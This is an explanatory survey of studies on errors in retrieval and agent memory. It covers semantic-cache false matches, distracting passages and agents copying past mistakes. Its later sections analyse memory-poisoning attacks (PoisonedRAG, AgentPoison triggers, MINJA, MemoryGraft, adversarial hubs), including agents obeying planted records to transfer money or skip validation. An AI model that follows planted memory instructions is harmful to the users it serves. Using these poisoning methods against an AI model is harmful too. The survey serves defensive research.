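Real hubs are much milder than this one. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) embedded 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and medicine, with BGE-large. They took the 1% that came up most often in searches and measured how many of 5,571 test queries would return each one in the top ten. The typical hub was returned for about 6 queries and one at the 99th percentile for about 16, while an average document would be returned for 0.6. These hubs came up roughly 10 to 30 times as often as average, but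 still for fewer than 0.3% of queries. Some may simply have been good answers to several questions.

One might expect glossaries and overviews to become hubs, because they touch on everything. Pathak and Sharma collected 1,500 such passages and found that they were no more hub-like than random documents. A text can be general in subject without lying in the middle of the embedding space. (Attackers can also build hubs on purpose, and those reach far more queries.)

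### When a false match is the answer

A semantic cache stores questions with their answers. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the software returns the stored answer without calling the language model, which saves time and money. Because no model can reject the match, every false match gives the user a wrong answer, which makes semantic caches useful for measuring false matches. For example, "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" are very similar but need different answers.

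Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested fixed thresholds on two public datasets that group questions with the same answer. One has 60,000 chatbot prompts, including many paraphrases written by a language model, and the other has 150,000 search-engine queries. The cache started empty and received the questions one at a time. The last column below is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that came from the cache.

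| Dataset | Threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong, share of all requests | Wrong, share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

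Almost every chatbot prompt had an earlier neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.80, so a threshold of 0.80 filters out very little. Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halves the number of wrong answers, but only because the cache answers half as many questions. The share of cached answers that are wrong stays at about 7%. Some of that 7% is probably due to bad labelling, since a blinded human check found that the datasets' labels are unreliable for very similar questions. Xin and Abouelseoud conclude that the absolute error rates are overstated.

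*TweakLLM* (2025) reports a broadly similar result on pairs of questions from Quora, where about 10% of cache hits were wrong at a threshold of 0.70. The dataset deliberately includes difficult pairs, such as questions about George H.W. Bush and George W. Bush.

vCache, a design from 2025, replaces the single threshold with one for each stored question, learned from whether earlier matches would have been right. The operator sets a limit on the share of requests that may get a wrong answer. Xin and Abouelseoud rebuilt it and set the limit at 1%. Wrong answers stayed far below that, at 0.02% of chatbot prompts and 0.12% of search queries, but the cache answered only 1.2% and 0.8% of requests. Their version needs at least four real observations of a stored question before it will reuse the answer, and paraphrases tend to spread their matches over several entries, so few entries ever get that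 many.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) reports that vCache answered more at the same limit, about 7% of chatbot prompts and 5% of search queries. The paper's own method, Surplus, answered between 8% and 12%. By either set of figures, a cache that keeps its errors this low has to pass most questions on to the model.

Similarity throws away information that would help. Xin and Abouelseoud calculate that a perfect checker, called in for the doubtful matches, would let the cache answer up to 21 percentage points more of the chatbot prompts and 28 points more of the search queries, with no more errors than a plain threshold. They then tried a real checker, a small model that reads the new question next to the stored answer. Off the shelf, it gained between 0.9 and 3.1 points on the chatbot prompts. On the search queries it did worse than a plain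 threshold at five of six settings. After training on doubtful matches from the same dataset, it beat the threshold at all 18 settings across three datasets. (Xin has a commercial product in this area, but the paper does report the failures.)

A cache can match a query correctly and still return a wrong answer if the stored answer was wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a vCache-style cache for agents in which 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong. The agent's fresh answers were right only 8% to 38% of the time, and the cache stored them without checking. vCache limits how often a reused answer differs from what the model would have answered, so if the model is usually wrong, a cache that stays within that limit will usually return wrong answers too.

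### What a distracting passage does to a reader

Most agent memories hand their records to a language model, which can ignore the ones that do not apply. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how well models do this. They gave a model a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to answer from the passage or to give a fixed "no response" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

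$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q, p)$$

Amiraz and colleagues called a passage weak if this value was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. Some passages came from a Wikipedia search, and a language model wrote others to be misleading. In the main test, the prompt contained a passage with the right answer, either alone or with one distractor. They averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with the right passage alone, and the percentage points it lost when a distractor was added.

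| Model | Correct with right passage alone | Points lost to a hard distractor | Points lost to a weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 5.9 | 1.0 |

The weak passages had little effect on the larger models. Even with a hard passage, every model answered at least two thirds of the questions correctly. These models are all from 2024, so current ones may well be less affected, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama still lost about 6 points.

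One of the questions was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said it was a popular misconception that the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but Falcon-3-3B still gave that film as its answer. The distractor had a distracting effect of 1.00 on that model but only 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. Differences that large are not typical, since the models largely agreed on which passages were the most distracting.

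The irrelevant passages that ranked highest in a search were also the most distracting, and re-ranking the results with a second model made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting. This makes sense, because an irrelevant passage that both the search and the second model rank highly is likely to seem relevant to the agent too. A better search should return fewer irrelevant records, but the ones that remain may be harder for the agent to ignore.

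The effect on overall accuracy also depends on the base rate from the start of the section. If 10% of queries retrieved one hard distractor alongside the right record, and each distractor lowered accuracy on its query by 10 points, overall accuracy would fall by only one point. A semantic cache that made false matches just as often would give wrong answers to 10% of queries. The reader model does worse when the right record is missing. When Amiraz and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five passages, none of which contained the answer, it got 12.8% of the questions right. Training on hard distractors raised that to 32.0%, so some of this weakness can be fixed.

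### Copying old mistakes

An agent uses the record of a past task as a model for the new one, so the record can do more than distract it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records and retrieved four past tasks each time. Another planned a car's path using the single most similar past case. The third identified types of network attack using three past cases.

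Each agent started with 100 to 180 worked examples and then attempted a long series of tasks under different rules about what to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that an automatic check approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
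| Attempts that matched the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, and clearly worse for two of the agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right. As the store grew, the most similar past task became more similar to the new one, so the agent copied more. It also stored the mistakes it copied, which could then be retrieved for later similar tasks.

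Copying alone would not make an agent perform worse than it does without a memory. Suppose an agent that succeeds at 40% of tasks by itself copies an old solution half the time. It succeeds at 70% if all the old solutions are right, and at 40%, the same as before, if only 40% of them are right. Storing every attempt does harm because it dilutes the good examples with the agent's own average work.

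The bottom row is an upper limit, because it relies on correct answers that an agent in real use would not have. The automatic check is more realistic. It nearly doubled the success rate on hospital records, but the driving agent performed worse with it than if it had stored nothing.

In these experiments the search usually retrieved a task that really was similar, and the problem was in the record itself. Agents followed records less when the match was poor. With the fixed memory of driving cases, the matches were weak and so was the copying. A spurious retrieval should therefore do less harm here when it is obviously off-topic than when it looks right. The network agent hardly reacted to the quality of its memory.

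### Personal facts in the wrong conversation

Chat assistants store facts about the user as well as past tasks, and a true fact can still be irrelevant to a request. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 language models handle such facts. Each of its 200 test cases pairs a request with between 4 and 16 memories about the user, some from an unrelated part of life. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of those memories, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rate was 53%. In some of the worst cases, memories about education and formative experiences affected answers about health.

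Another 200 cases paired a factual question with memories of the user's beliefs or identity, and a reply failed if it was biased towards them. The median failure rate on these cases was 97%.

Neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues generated the cases with a search procedure that kept the combinations most likely to make models fail, then checked them on models not used in the search. People reviewed every case for realism, but realistic cases can still be rare. The main test also put all the memories in the prompt, so it measures what a model does with an irrelevant memory, not how often a search would return one. A similarity search would never have returned many of those memories. The ones it did return would be closer to the request, and the results on distracting passages suggest that closer memories are harder to ignore.

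Some models were much better than others at ignoring irrelevant memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both kinds of case. Another 100 cases required the model to use a memory, so that ignoring every memory would not earn a good result overall. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these. Across the 18 models, the ability to use a relevant memory was only weakly related to the ability to ignore an irrelevant one, so a high score on an ordinary memory benchmark is a poor predictor of how a model will handle a false match.

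## How few planted records are enough to poison a store?

A single planted record can be enough, because it only has to be closer to a query than the k-th best genuine match. The share of the store it makes up hardly matters. Let $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ be the similarities of the genuine records to a query, from highest to lowest. Top-k retrieval returns a planted record with similarity $p$ whenever

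$$p > s_k$$

In the invoice example, A (Harlow Print bills in euros) scores 0.89 and B (the second-signature rule) scores 0.78. With k = 2, a planted record that scores 0.80 takes B's place. If the owner adds a million notes about office furniture, the planted share of the store falls from one in five to one in a million, but $s_2$ is still 0.78 and the search still returns the planted record. One more genuine note about paying Harlow Print would keep the planted record out if that note scored above 0.80.

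Filling every place is harder than getting into one. Suppose an attacker plants several records with similarities $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots$ Each one uses up a place, so the search returns the $j$-th of them only if

$$p_j > s_{k-j+1}$$

Two planted records that score 0.85 and 0.80 would still take only one place in the example, because the second would have to outscore A.

Planted records are easiest to retrieve when the store holds little related to the request. When the owner asked for a lunch booking, the second-best genuine record scored 0, so almost any planted text about restaurants would have ranked in the top two. For requests like that, a similarity threshold may be the only obstacle to retrieving a planted record.

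### Count and share, measured separately

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses two public collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). The researchers planted five documents aimed at a single query in one test and five for every query at once in another, which raised the planted share more than 200-fold. The results below are for a hybrid search that merges keyword matches with an older kind of embedding.

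| Collection | Planted share of the store | Planted documents in the top ten | Queries with a relevant document still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | none | 0 | 66.3% |
| SciFact | 0.10% | 5.0 | 54.7% |
| SciFact | 22% | 6.3 | 41.0% |
| NFCorpus | none | 0 | 62.2% |
| NFCorpus | 0.14% | 4.2 | 55.1% |
| NFCorpus | 31% | 6.2 | 52.0% |

The first five planted documents made up most of those that reached a query's top ten. The other 1,500 or so added only one or two, which were aimed at other queries that happened to be close to that one. A single planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact query and 89% of NFCorpus queries.

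These attackers knew the exact query, which is a generous assumption. On longer SciFact queries, attackers who knew only about a fifth of the significant words still got at least one of their five documents into the top ten 39.5% of the time, and those who knew two fifths did so 89.5% of the time. Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, and a model that was also given a relevant document might still have answered correctly.

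A bigger store gives some protection, because a few of the new records will be close to the query. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one text for each question and enlarged the store from 100,000 to 21 million Wikipedia passages. The share of planted texts fell by a factor of about 210, but a planted text's chance of reaching the top ten fell only from 86.4% to 74.2%.

As with the random strings in the crowding experiments, some planted texts were more at risk than others of being pushed out of the top ten. When the store held half a million passages, 83.6% of them were still there, whereas almost none would have been if the risk had been equal.

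The share of questions on which the attack succeeded fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%. As the paper suggests, this may be because the prompt contained more genuine evidence. But in the paper's standard set-up the model read only the top five passages, so some planted texts may have dropped to sixth place or lower.

### Four attacks and what they required

Researchers first showed in 2024 that an attacker has to plant very little. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) got language models to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question by adding false texts to a document store. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to agents that drove a simulated car, answered questions or managed hospital records. Its planted records took effect only when a request contained a phrase the attacker had chosen.

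Both attacks assumed that the attacker could write to the store. MINJA, described by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, did not need that access. An ordinary user talked to an agent whose users all share one memory, and the agent wrote the bad records itself. In *MemoryGraft* (December 2025), Srivastava and He planted records disguised as the agent's own past successes.

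| Attack | Attacker had to know | Attacker had to control | Search | Store | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | The question | Five texts per question | Embeddings, top 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million texts | Wrong answer appears in the reply | 91–99% |
| AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues) | The embedding model or a similar one | 2 to 20 records, plus a phrase in the user's request | Embeddings | 700 to 23,000 records | All retrieved records are planted; intended harm occurs | 81.2%; 62.6% |
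| MINJA (Dong and colleagues) | A name or term the victim would mention | Only their own requests | Embeddings, top 3 to 5 | 0 or 4 records at the start | Agent follows the planted reasoning | 76.8% |
| MemoryGraft (Srivastava and He) | Which documents the agent would read | One document, with code that the agent runs | Keywords and embeddings, top 3 from each | 110 records | Share of retrieved records that are planted | 47.9% |

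Each percentage in the last column measures something different, so the column can't be used to rank the attacks. Most of the language models were from 2023 and 2024, so the results are better evidence about searches than about how a current model would react.

### PoisonedRAG: five texts for five places

Five planted texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest store that Zou and colleagues used. With Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, an attacker who did not know the embedding model succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three stores. An attacker who knew the model did no better, succeeding on 97%, 94% and 90%.

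The search returned five texts, as many as the attacker had planted. In the smallest store, an average of 4.8 of those five were planted. A weaker attack on the same questions got only about 2.4 planted texts into the five and succeeded 69% of the time. Success also fell when the search returned more than five texts or the attacker planted fewer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that with five planted texts, a top-20 search adds fifteen natural ones that may dilute or override them.

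Retrieval alone was not enough to make the model give the wrong answer. In one comparison, texts that did not support that answer filled all five places in the retrieved results, and the model gave it only 3% of the time.

The 90% figure also depends on how one counts successful attacks. Zou and colleagues asked 100 factual questions with short answers and counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When they read the replies themselves, the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

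*SilentRetrieval* reran PoisonedRAG on a store of 361,000 passages, with a small Llama 2 model as the reader and one planted text per question instead of five. The wrong answer appeared in 64.3% of replies, down from 97% for a Llama 2 model of the same size in the original experiment. A second model classified the reply as endorsing the wrong answer in only 48.2% of cases.

That rerun appears in a paper promoting a rival attack, and the paper's judge looks lenient. The judge counted 21.3% of replies as successes for a version of the paper's own attack whose planted text did not contain the wrong answer. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures. One planted text per question can still do a lot of damage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which also allowed only one text per question, reports better results than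 earlier attacks.

### What AgentPoison's 80% measures

The abstract of *AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records planted. That figure matches the retrieval result, in which the search returned only planted records for 81.2% of requests containing the trigger phrase. The intended harm, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of cases.

Even 62.6% may be too high. In one version of the hospital agent, every search returned only planted records, yet the agent took the attacker's intended action just 21.5% of the time. The reported rate of harm was 65.6%, but the same agent failed 62.3% of its tasks without any attack, so some of that harm may have been ordinary failure.

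The claim that less than 0.1% of records were planted is correct for two of the three agents. Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among 23,000 for the driving agent and 4 among 10,000 for the question-answering agent, but 2 among about 700 for the hospital agent, or 0.3%. The hospital agent's store originally held four records, and nearly every attack they tried worked on it, so they enlarged it.

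With a single planted record, retrieval still succeeded 62.0% of the time on average. The paper counts a retrieval as successful only when every returned record is planted, so one planted record can succeed only if the search returns a single record. The figure is therefore probably little guide to the risk for an agent that retrieves ten.

Store size matters little in this attack because few genuine records resemble a request that contains the special phrase. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the phrase into someone else's request. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average.

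### MINJA and the competition from other users

The MINJA attack was designed to make an agent confuse one thing with another, such as by answering questions about one patient with another patient's data. Dong and colleagues report that 98.2% of attempts to write a bad record succeeded. The agent later followed the planted reasoning in 76.8% of the victim's requests, with averages ranging from 57.0% to 98.9% across settings.

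However, the stores started nearly empty, with either zero or four records. The researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 requests from other users. None of the other users' requests mentioned the targeted patient, medicine or product, so the planted records had few close competitors.

Another test varied the number of other requests while keeping the attack the same size. It covered three targets in each setting. The table shows the attack success rate.

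| Requests from other users | Hospital agent, patients | Hospital agent, medicines | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

The attacker's share of the traffic fell from 38% to 13% in all three settings, but success fell sharply only for patients, so share alone doesn't explain the drop. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about patients are short and similar, so a question about one patient can easily match a record about another. Also, fewer attempts to write a bad record succeeded in that setting, which explains part of the drop.

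Planted records can also compete with each other. When an earlier attack had filled the memory with records about a different target, a new attack's success rate fell from 50.0% to 30.0% in a test on one patient and from 86.7% to 70.0% in a test on one medicine.

MINJA's most limiting assumption is that users share a memory. If each user had a separate memory, an attacker would first have to get into the victim's account. Dong and colleagues consider this more feasible than gaining a developer's access.

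### MemoryGraft: false memories of success

Srivastava and He planted ten records in the memory of an open-source agent that writes and runs code for data analysis. The records described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step, as methods that had worked.

The ten planted records made up 9% of a store of 110. Over 12 ordinary requests, they accounted for 23 of the 48 records retrieved, about five times their share of the store. This was partly because the search returned any record in the top three of either its keyword or its embedding results, which gave each planted record two chances to appear.

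This test was small, and the researchers wrote both the requests and the planted records. The 100 harmless records that competed with the planted ones for retrieval also came from the attacker's document. The researchers acknowledge that the attacker knew which files the agent would read. In a store full of real work on similar tasks, the planted records might have been retrieved less often.

Srivastava and He also say the agent adopts the shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. The experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found makes copying plausible. This type of agent saves each task it considers successful, so a copied shortcut would become a genuine record of its own work, and deleting the ten planted records would not remove it.

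### One record for many queries

An attacker who plants five texts per question needs 5,000 texts to target 1,000 questions. A single deliberately made hub could appear in the results for all 1,000, although it could hardly contain a believable wrong answer to each. Hubs are better suited to advertising, or to pushing useful records out of the results.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, using a search that finds pictures from written captions. They added one altered image to a gallery of 5,000. It ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, while the most common natural hub ranked first for 102. The attacker knew the embedding model and had 100 sample captions, but did not need to know anything about the other images.

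A simple bound shows when this is possible. Take $n$ queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and a record $r$, all of length 1, and let $c$ be the average of the queries. The record's average similarity to them is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot r = c \cdot r \leq \|c\| \approx \sqrt{\bar{s}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between two queries. No record can do better than this on average, however it was made. In the caption test $\bar{s}$ was 0.219, which puts the ceiling at about 0.47. The hub reached 0.392. That was enough, because captions had an average similarity of only 0.311 to the very images they described.

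Text memories should be harder to attack in this way, because a text query is usually much closer to the right text record than a caption is to its picture. If an agent's requests have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other, a hub's average similarity to them can be at most about 0.71, so it would rarely rank first if the right record usually scores 0.8. It could still reach the top ten whenever the tenth-best genuine record scored low.

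Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when they searched for images with other images. Their hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the embedding model, but reached the top ten for 67% to 91%. (The gallery held just 200 images, so ten results covered a twentieth of it.)

Queries on a single topic are closer together, so one planted record can rank first for a larger share of them. A hub aimed at a group of related captions ranked first for all of them and for 8.6% of captions in general. An attacker who targets only queries about invoices therefore has an easier task than one who targets all queries.

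### When the attacker knows less

Not knowing the embedding model weakens some attacks much more than others. PoisonedRAG worked just as well without that knowledge, presumably because a text close in meaning to a known question scores well with most models. The attack in *SilentRetrieval* was tuned to one model and did worse on five other systems, two of them commercial. Its planted texts reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of questions, down from 84.6%, and its success rate fell from 57.5% to 39.3%.

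Hubs depended far more on guessing the target model correctly. When the attacker had a model closely related to the target, the image hub still ranked first for about 76% of captions. Against two less similar models, it ranked first for 0.15%, compared with 0.02% for a random image. The attacker also lacked the exact model used by an image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. There, hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

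The hubs were also weaker when the attacker didn't know what users would ask. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 100 sample captions with texts from other datasets, the hub ranked first for 35.8% of captions when they used video descriptions, 10.6% with sound descriptions and 4.8% with bird descriptions. The attacker still knew the embedding model in that test.

A conversational memory adds another obstacle because the attacker normally has to go through text. In *Hub-based memory poisoning*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, Root tests direct access and text-only access separately. In the privileged version, the attacker inserts vectors directly into memory, which gives an upper limit on the damage. In the realistic version, the attacker has to use text. This attacker knows the type of memory and how it retrieves records, and can draw on conversations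 already stored there, but does not know future questions.

An attacker who inserts a vector directly can place it anywhere in the embedding space, whereas the embedding model determines where an inserted text goes. Root concludes that hubs are an effective way to make an agent's answers worse overall with very little information about the agent. This gives the attacker less control than PoisonedRAG, because the attacker degrades many answers without choosing what any of them will be.

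## Do planted records still work in busy memories and real products?

Planted records still work in busy memories, but they affect far fewer requests than in the nearly empty memories of the early experiments. In one benchmark, agents with about 50 earlier sessions in memory did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even so, a single planted text affected up to 45% of the test runs at least once. Companies have tried to plant records in commercial assistants, and researchers have shown that it is possible, but their reports do not identify anyone harmed by a planted record.

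### MINJA against six genuine records

MINJA is an attack in which an ordinary user gets a shared agent to write bad records into its memory. The original tests began with a nearly empty memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent, again trying to make it confuse one patient with another. They compared an empty memory with one that held six genuine records, two about the targeted patient and four on general medical questions.

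| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six genuine records | Injection success, six genuine records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 0% | 99.95% |

Injection success is the share of attempts in which the agent took in the planted instruction. It was 100% for both models when the memory was empty.

The two models resisted the attack in different ways. GPT-4o-mini took in fewer of the planted instructions. The victim's question named one patient and the planted records named two, so Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues think that genuine records about the one patient ranked higher. Llama took in nearly every planted instruction but never acted on one, apparently because it copied the correct examples retrieved with them. Copying retrieved work seems to have protected the patient here, although it spread an agent's mistakes in the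 experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

Further runs with GPT-4o-mini roughly separate the two effects. Increasing the attack requests from two to four made little difference when the search returned three records. With four requests, success rose to 20% when the search returned five records and 38% when it returned ten. The memory held only about ten records, six genuine and four planted, so a top-10 search returned nearly all of them and genuine records could not displace planted ones. The remaining gap between 38% and the 62% success rate with an empty memory probably comes from the model following the genuine examples.

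Returning more records made PoisonedRAG less effective, because its planted texts already filled nearly all the top places. A longer list of results helps an attacker only when the planted records rank too low to appear in a shorter one.

The evidence from this retest is limited. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, but all of them targeted the same pair of patients and the same question. Some runs also seem to be missing, since no whole number out of 50 gives 6.7%. The search ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This doesn't measure meaning, and any extra text in a record, including the attacker's, adds to the distance. An embedding search might rank the same planted records higher.

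Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack, but the experiments on document stores showed that size alone gives little protection. Most of the protection here probably came from the two records about the targeted patient, and a patient nobody had asked about before would have no such records.

### One planted text, five memory systems

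MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is a better guide because it uses a 2026 model and tests agents over many sessions. It has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that one agent carries out in separate sessions that share a memory. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks are of one kind (office work, travel, banking or messaging). Another 31 mix the four kinds, and the last 31 repeat those mixed tasks after a long history of ordinary chats.

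In most runs, the attacker adds one piece of text to something the agent reads in its first session and does nothing after that. The attacker's aims are simple, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 or recommend a particular hotel, so it is easy to check whether the agent complied.

The five memory systems store different things. A-MEM writes one note per session and links related notes. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts, and Memora links such facts to the sessions they came from. Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relations. Letta keeps a searchable archive and a small core section that is always in the prompt. The searches use embeddings, in several cases combined with keywords or links, so the tests cover whole products rather than plain vector stores.

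The first results are for plain texts that the researchers had not tuned to any memory system. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna in trajectories with one kind of task.

| Memory system | Stored | Returned in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Affected when returned | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 38.7% |
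| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 23.2% | 24.7% |

How often a system stored the planted text poorly predicted how much harm it caused. Graphiti kept the text almost every time but had the fewest later tasks affected, because its search seldom returned it. Mem0 often failed to store the text, perhaps because the model that extracts facts left it out. In the other four systems, the agent complied in about a quarter of the tasks in which the text was retrieved.

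The task and trajectory columns measure different things. Planted texts affected fewer trajectories in Letta than in Graphiti, but about twice as many tasks. Given the average trajectory length, a planted text that had any effect changed about seven later tasks in Letta, compared with two or three in Graphiti. Letta's core section is a likely reason, since a text that gets into it is in every later prompt. A firm with a thousand agents might prefer a few badly affected ones that it can find and repair, or many that each make one mistake, and it would need both percentages to know which it had.

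The retrieval rates are high partly because these memories contained so little. Each trajectory began with an empty memory, and A-MEM's search returns up to five notes. For the first five tasks after the note was planted, A-MEM had at most five notes to choose from, so its search would return the planted note however poorly it matched. Based on the trajectory lengths, these early tasks make up 413 of the 709 tasks that came after planting, or 58%. A-MEM's 90% retrieval rate is therefore weak evidence that the planted text resembled the requests.

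Yang and colleagues also tested texts tuned to each memory system. The share of later tasks affected rose to 44% for A-MEM, 46% for Letta, 30% for Memora and 21% for Mem0, but only 9% for Graphiti. For A-MEM and Letta, most of the increase came after retrieval. Their agents complied with the tuned text in 47% and 64% of the tasks where it was retrieved, respectively. The one-in-four rate therefore applies to attackers who do not tune their text.

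Results also varied a lot between language models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the tuned text in every later task, but the agent complied in only 15% of them. GPT-5.4-mini complied in 0.3% of later tasks when it used Graphiti and in 49% when it used Memora. The researchers had tuned the texts on GPT-5.6-Luna, so an attacker who tuned them on another model might do better against that model.

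### After fifty earlier sessions

An agent that has worked for months already has records in its memory. To imitate one, Yang and colleagues loaded about 48 recorded chats into memory before the mixed tasks began, some 500 messages in all, including a chat about documentaries to watch. The table compares results on the mixed tasks without and with that history.

| Memory system | Returned: without | Returned: with | Later tasks affected: without | Later tasks affected: with | Trajectories affected: without | Trajectories affected: with |
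|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |

The paper does not label the texts in these runs as tuned or plain, but they were very probably tuned. Without the history, agents with Letta complied in 66% of cases where the task matched the attacker's aim and the text was retrieved. In the earlier trajectories, the rate was 64% for tuned texts and 24% for plain ones. The 24% rate therefore does not apply to these runs, and a plain text might do worse in a busy memory than the table suggests.

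With A-MEM, the share of later tasks affected fell from 44% to 4.7%, mostly because of mixing different kinds of tasks rather than because of the history. An agent booking a hotel, for example, seldom obeyed planted text about banking even when the search returned it. With A-MEM and no history, agents complied in 27% of retrievals during tasks of the targeted kind and 5% during other tasks. The history itself cut the share of affected tasks by one to two thirds for four of the systems.

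For A-MEM and Memora, the history protected agents by making the search less likely to retrieve the planted text. Once that text was in the prompt, agents complied about 12% of the time with or without the history. In the MINJA retest, genuine records seem to have helped the model as well as crowding the search. This may be because those records showed how to answer questions about the same patient, whereas a chat about documentaries doesn't show an agent how to handle a bank transfer.

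Letta went from the worst result to the best. Its search returned the planted text in only 8% of later tasks, and the agent did not comply in any of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that memories already in place influenced what Letta promoted to its core section. A planted text that arrives early can settle there, but one that arrives after dozens of chats may never get in. This fits a separate test in which the attacker planted a tuned text halfway through a trajectory instead of at the start. The share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% for Letta, but rose slightly for Mem0, from 21% to 25%. (The halfway runs leave fewer later tasks to count, so the comparison is rough.)

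In the Memora tests with a history, the researchers ran each of the 31 trajectories with four different aims, for a total of 124 runs and 2,596 later tasks. Agents complied with the attack in 138 of those tasks (5.3%), spread over 56 runs (45%), or an average of about two and a half times per affected run.

Both figures matter because the relevant one depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to slant hotel recommendations, 5.3% is a fair measure of how much bad advice users get. If the aim is to divert a payment, one success may be enough, and the relevant figure is 45%. This trajectory figure also depends on how many tasks the agents do after the text is planted. Here they did about 21 on average. An agent that did 200 would have more chances to be misled, unless the planted text had stopped appearing in its search results by then.

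The successes were also concentrated in certain runs. If every later task had carried the same independent risk of 5.3%, about 59% of the runs would have included at least one success, given their lengths, but only 45% did. A text that had worked once was probably more likely to work again.

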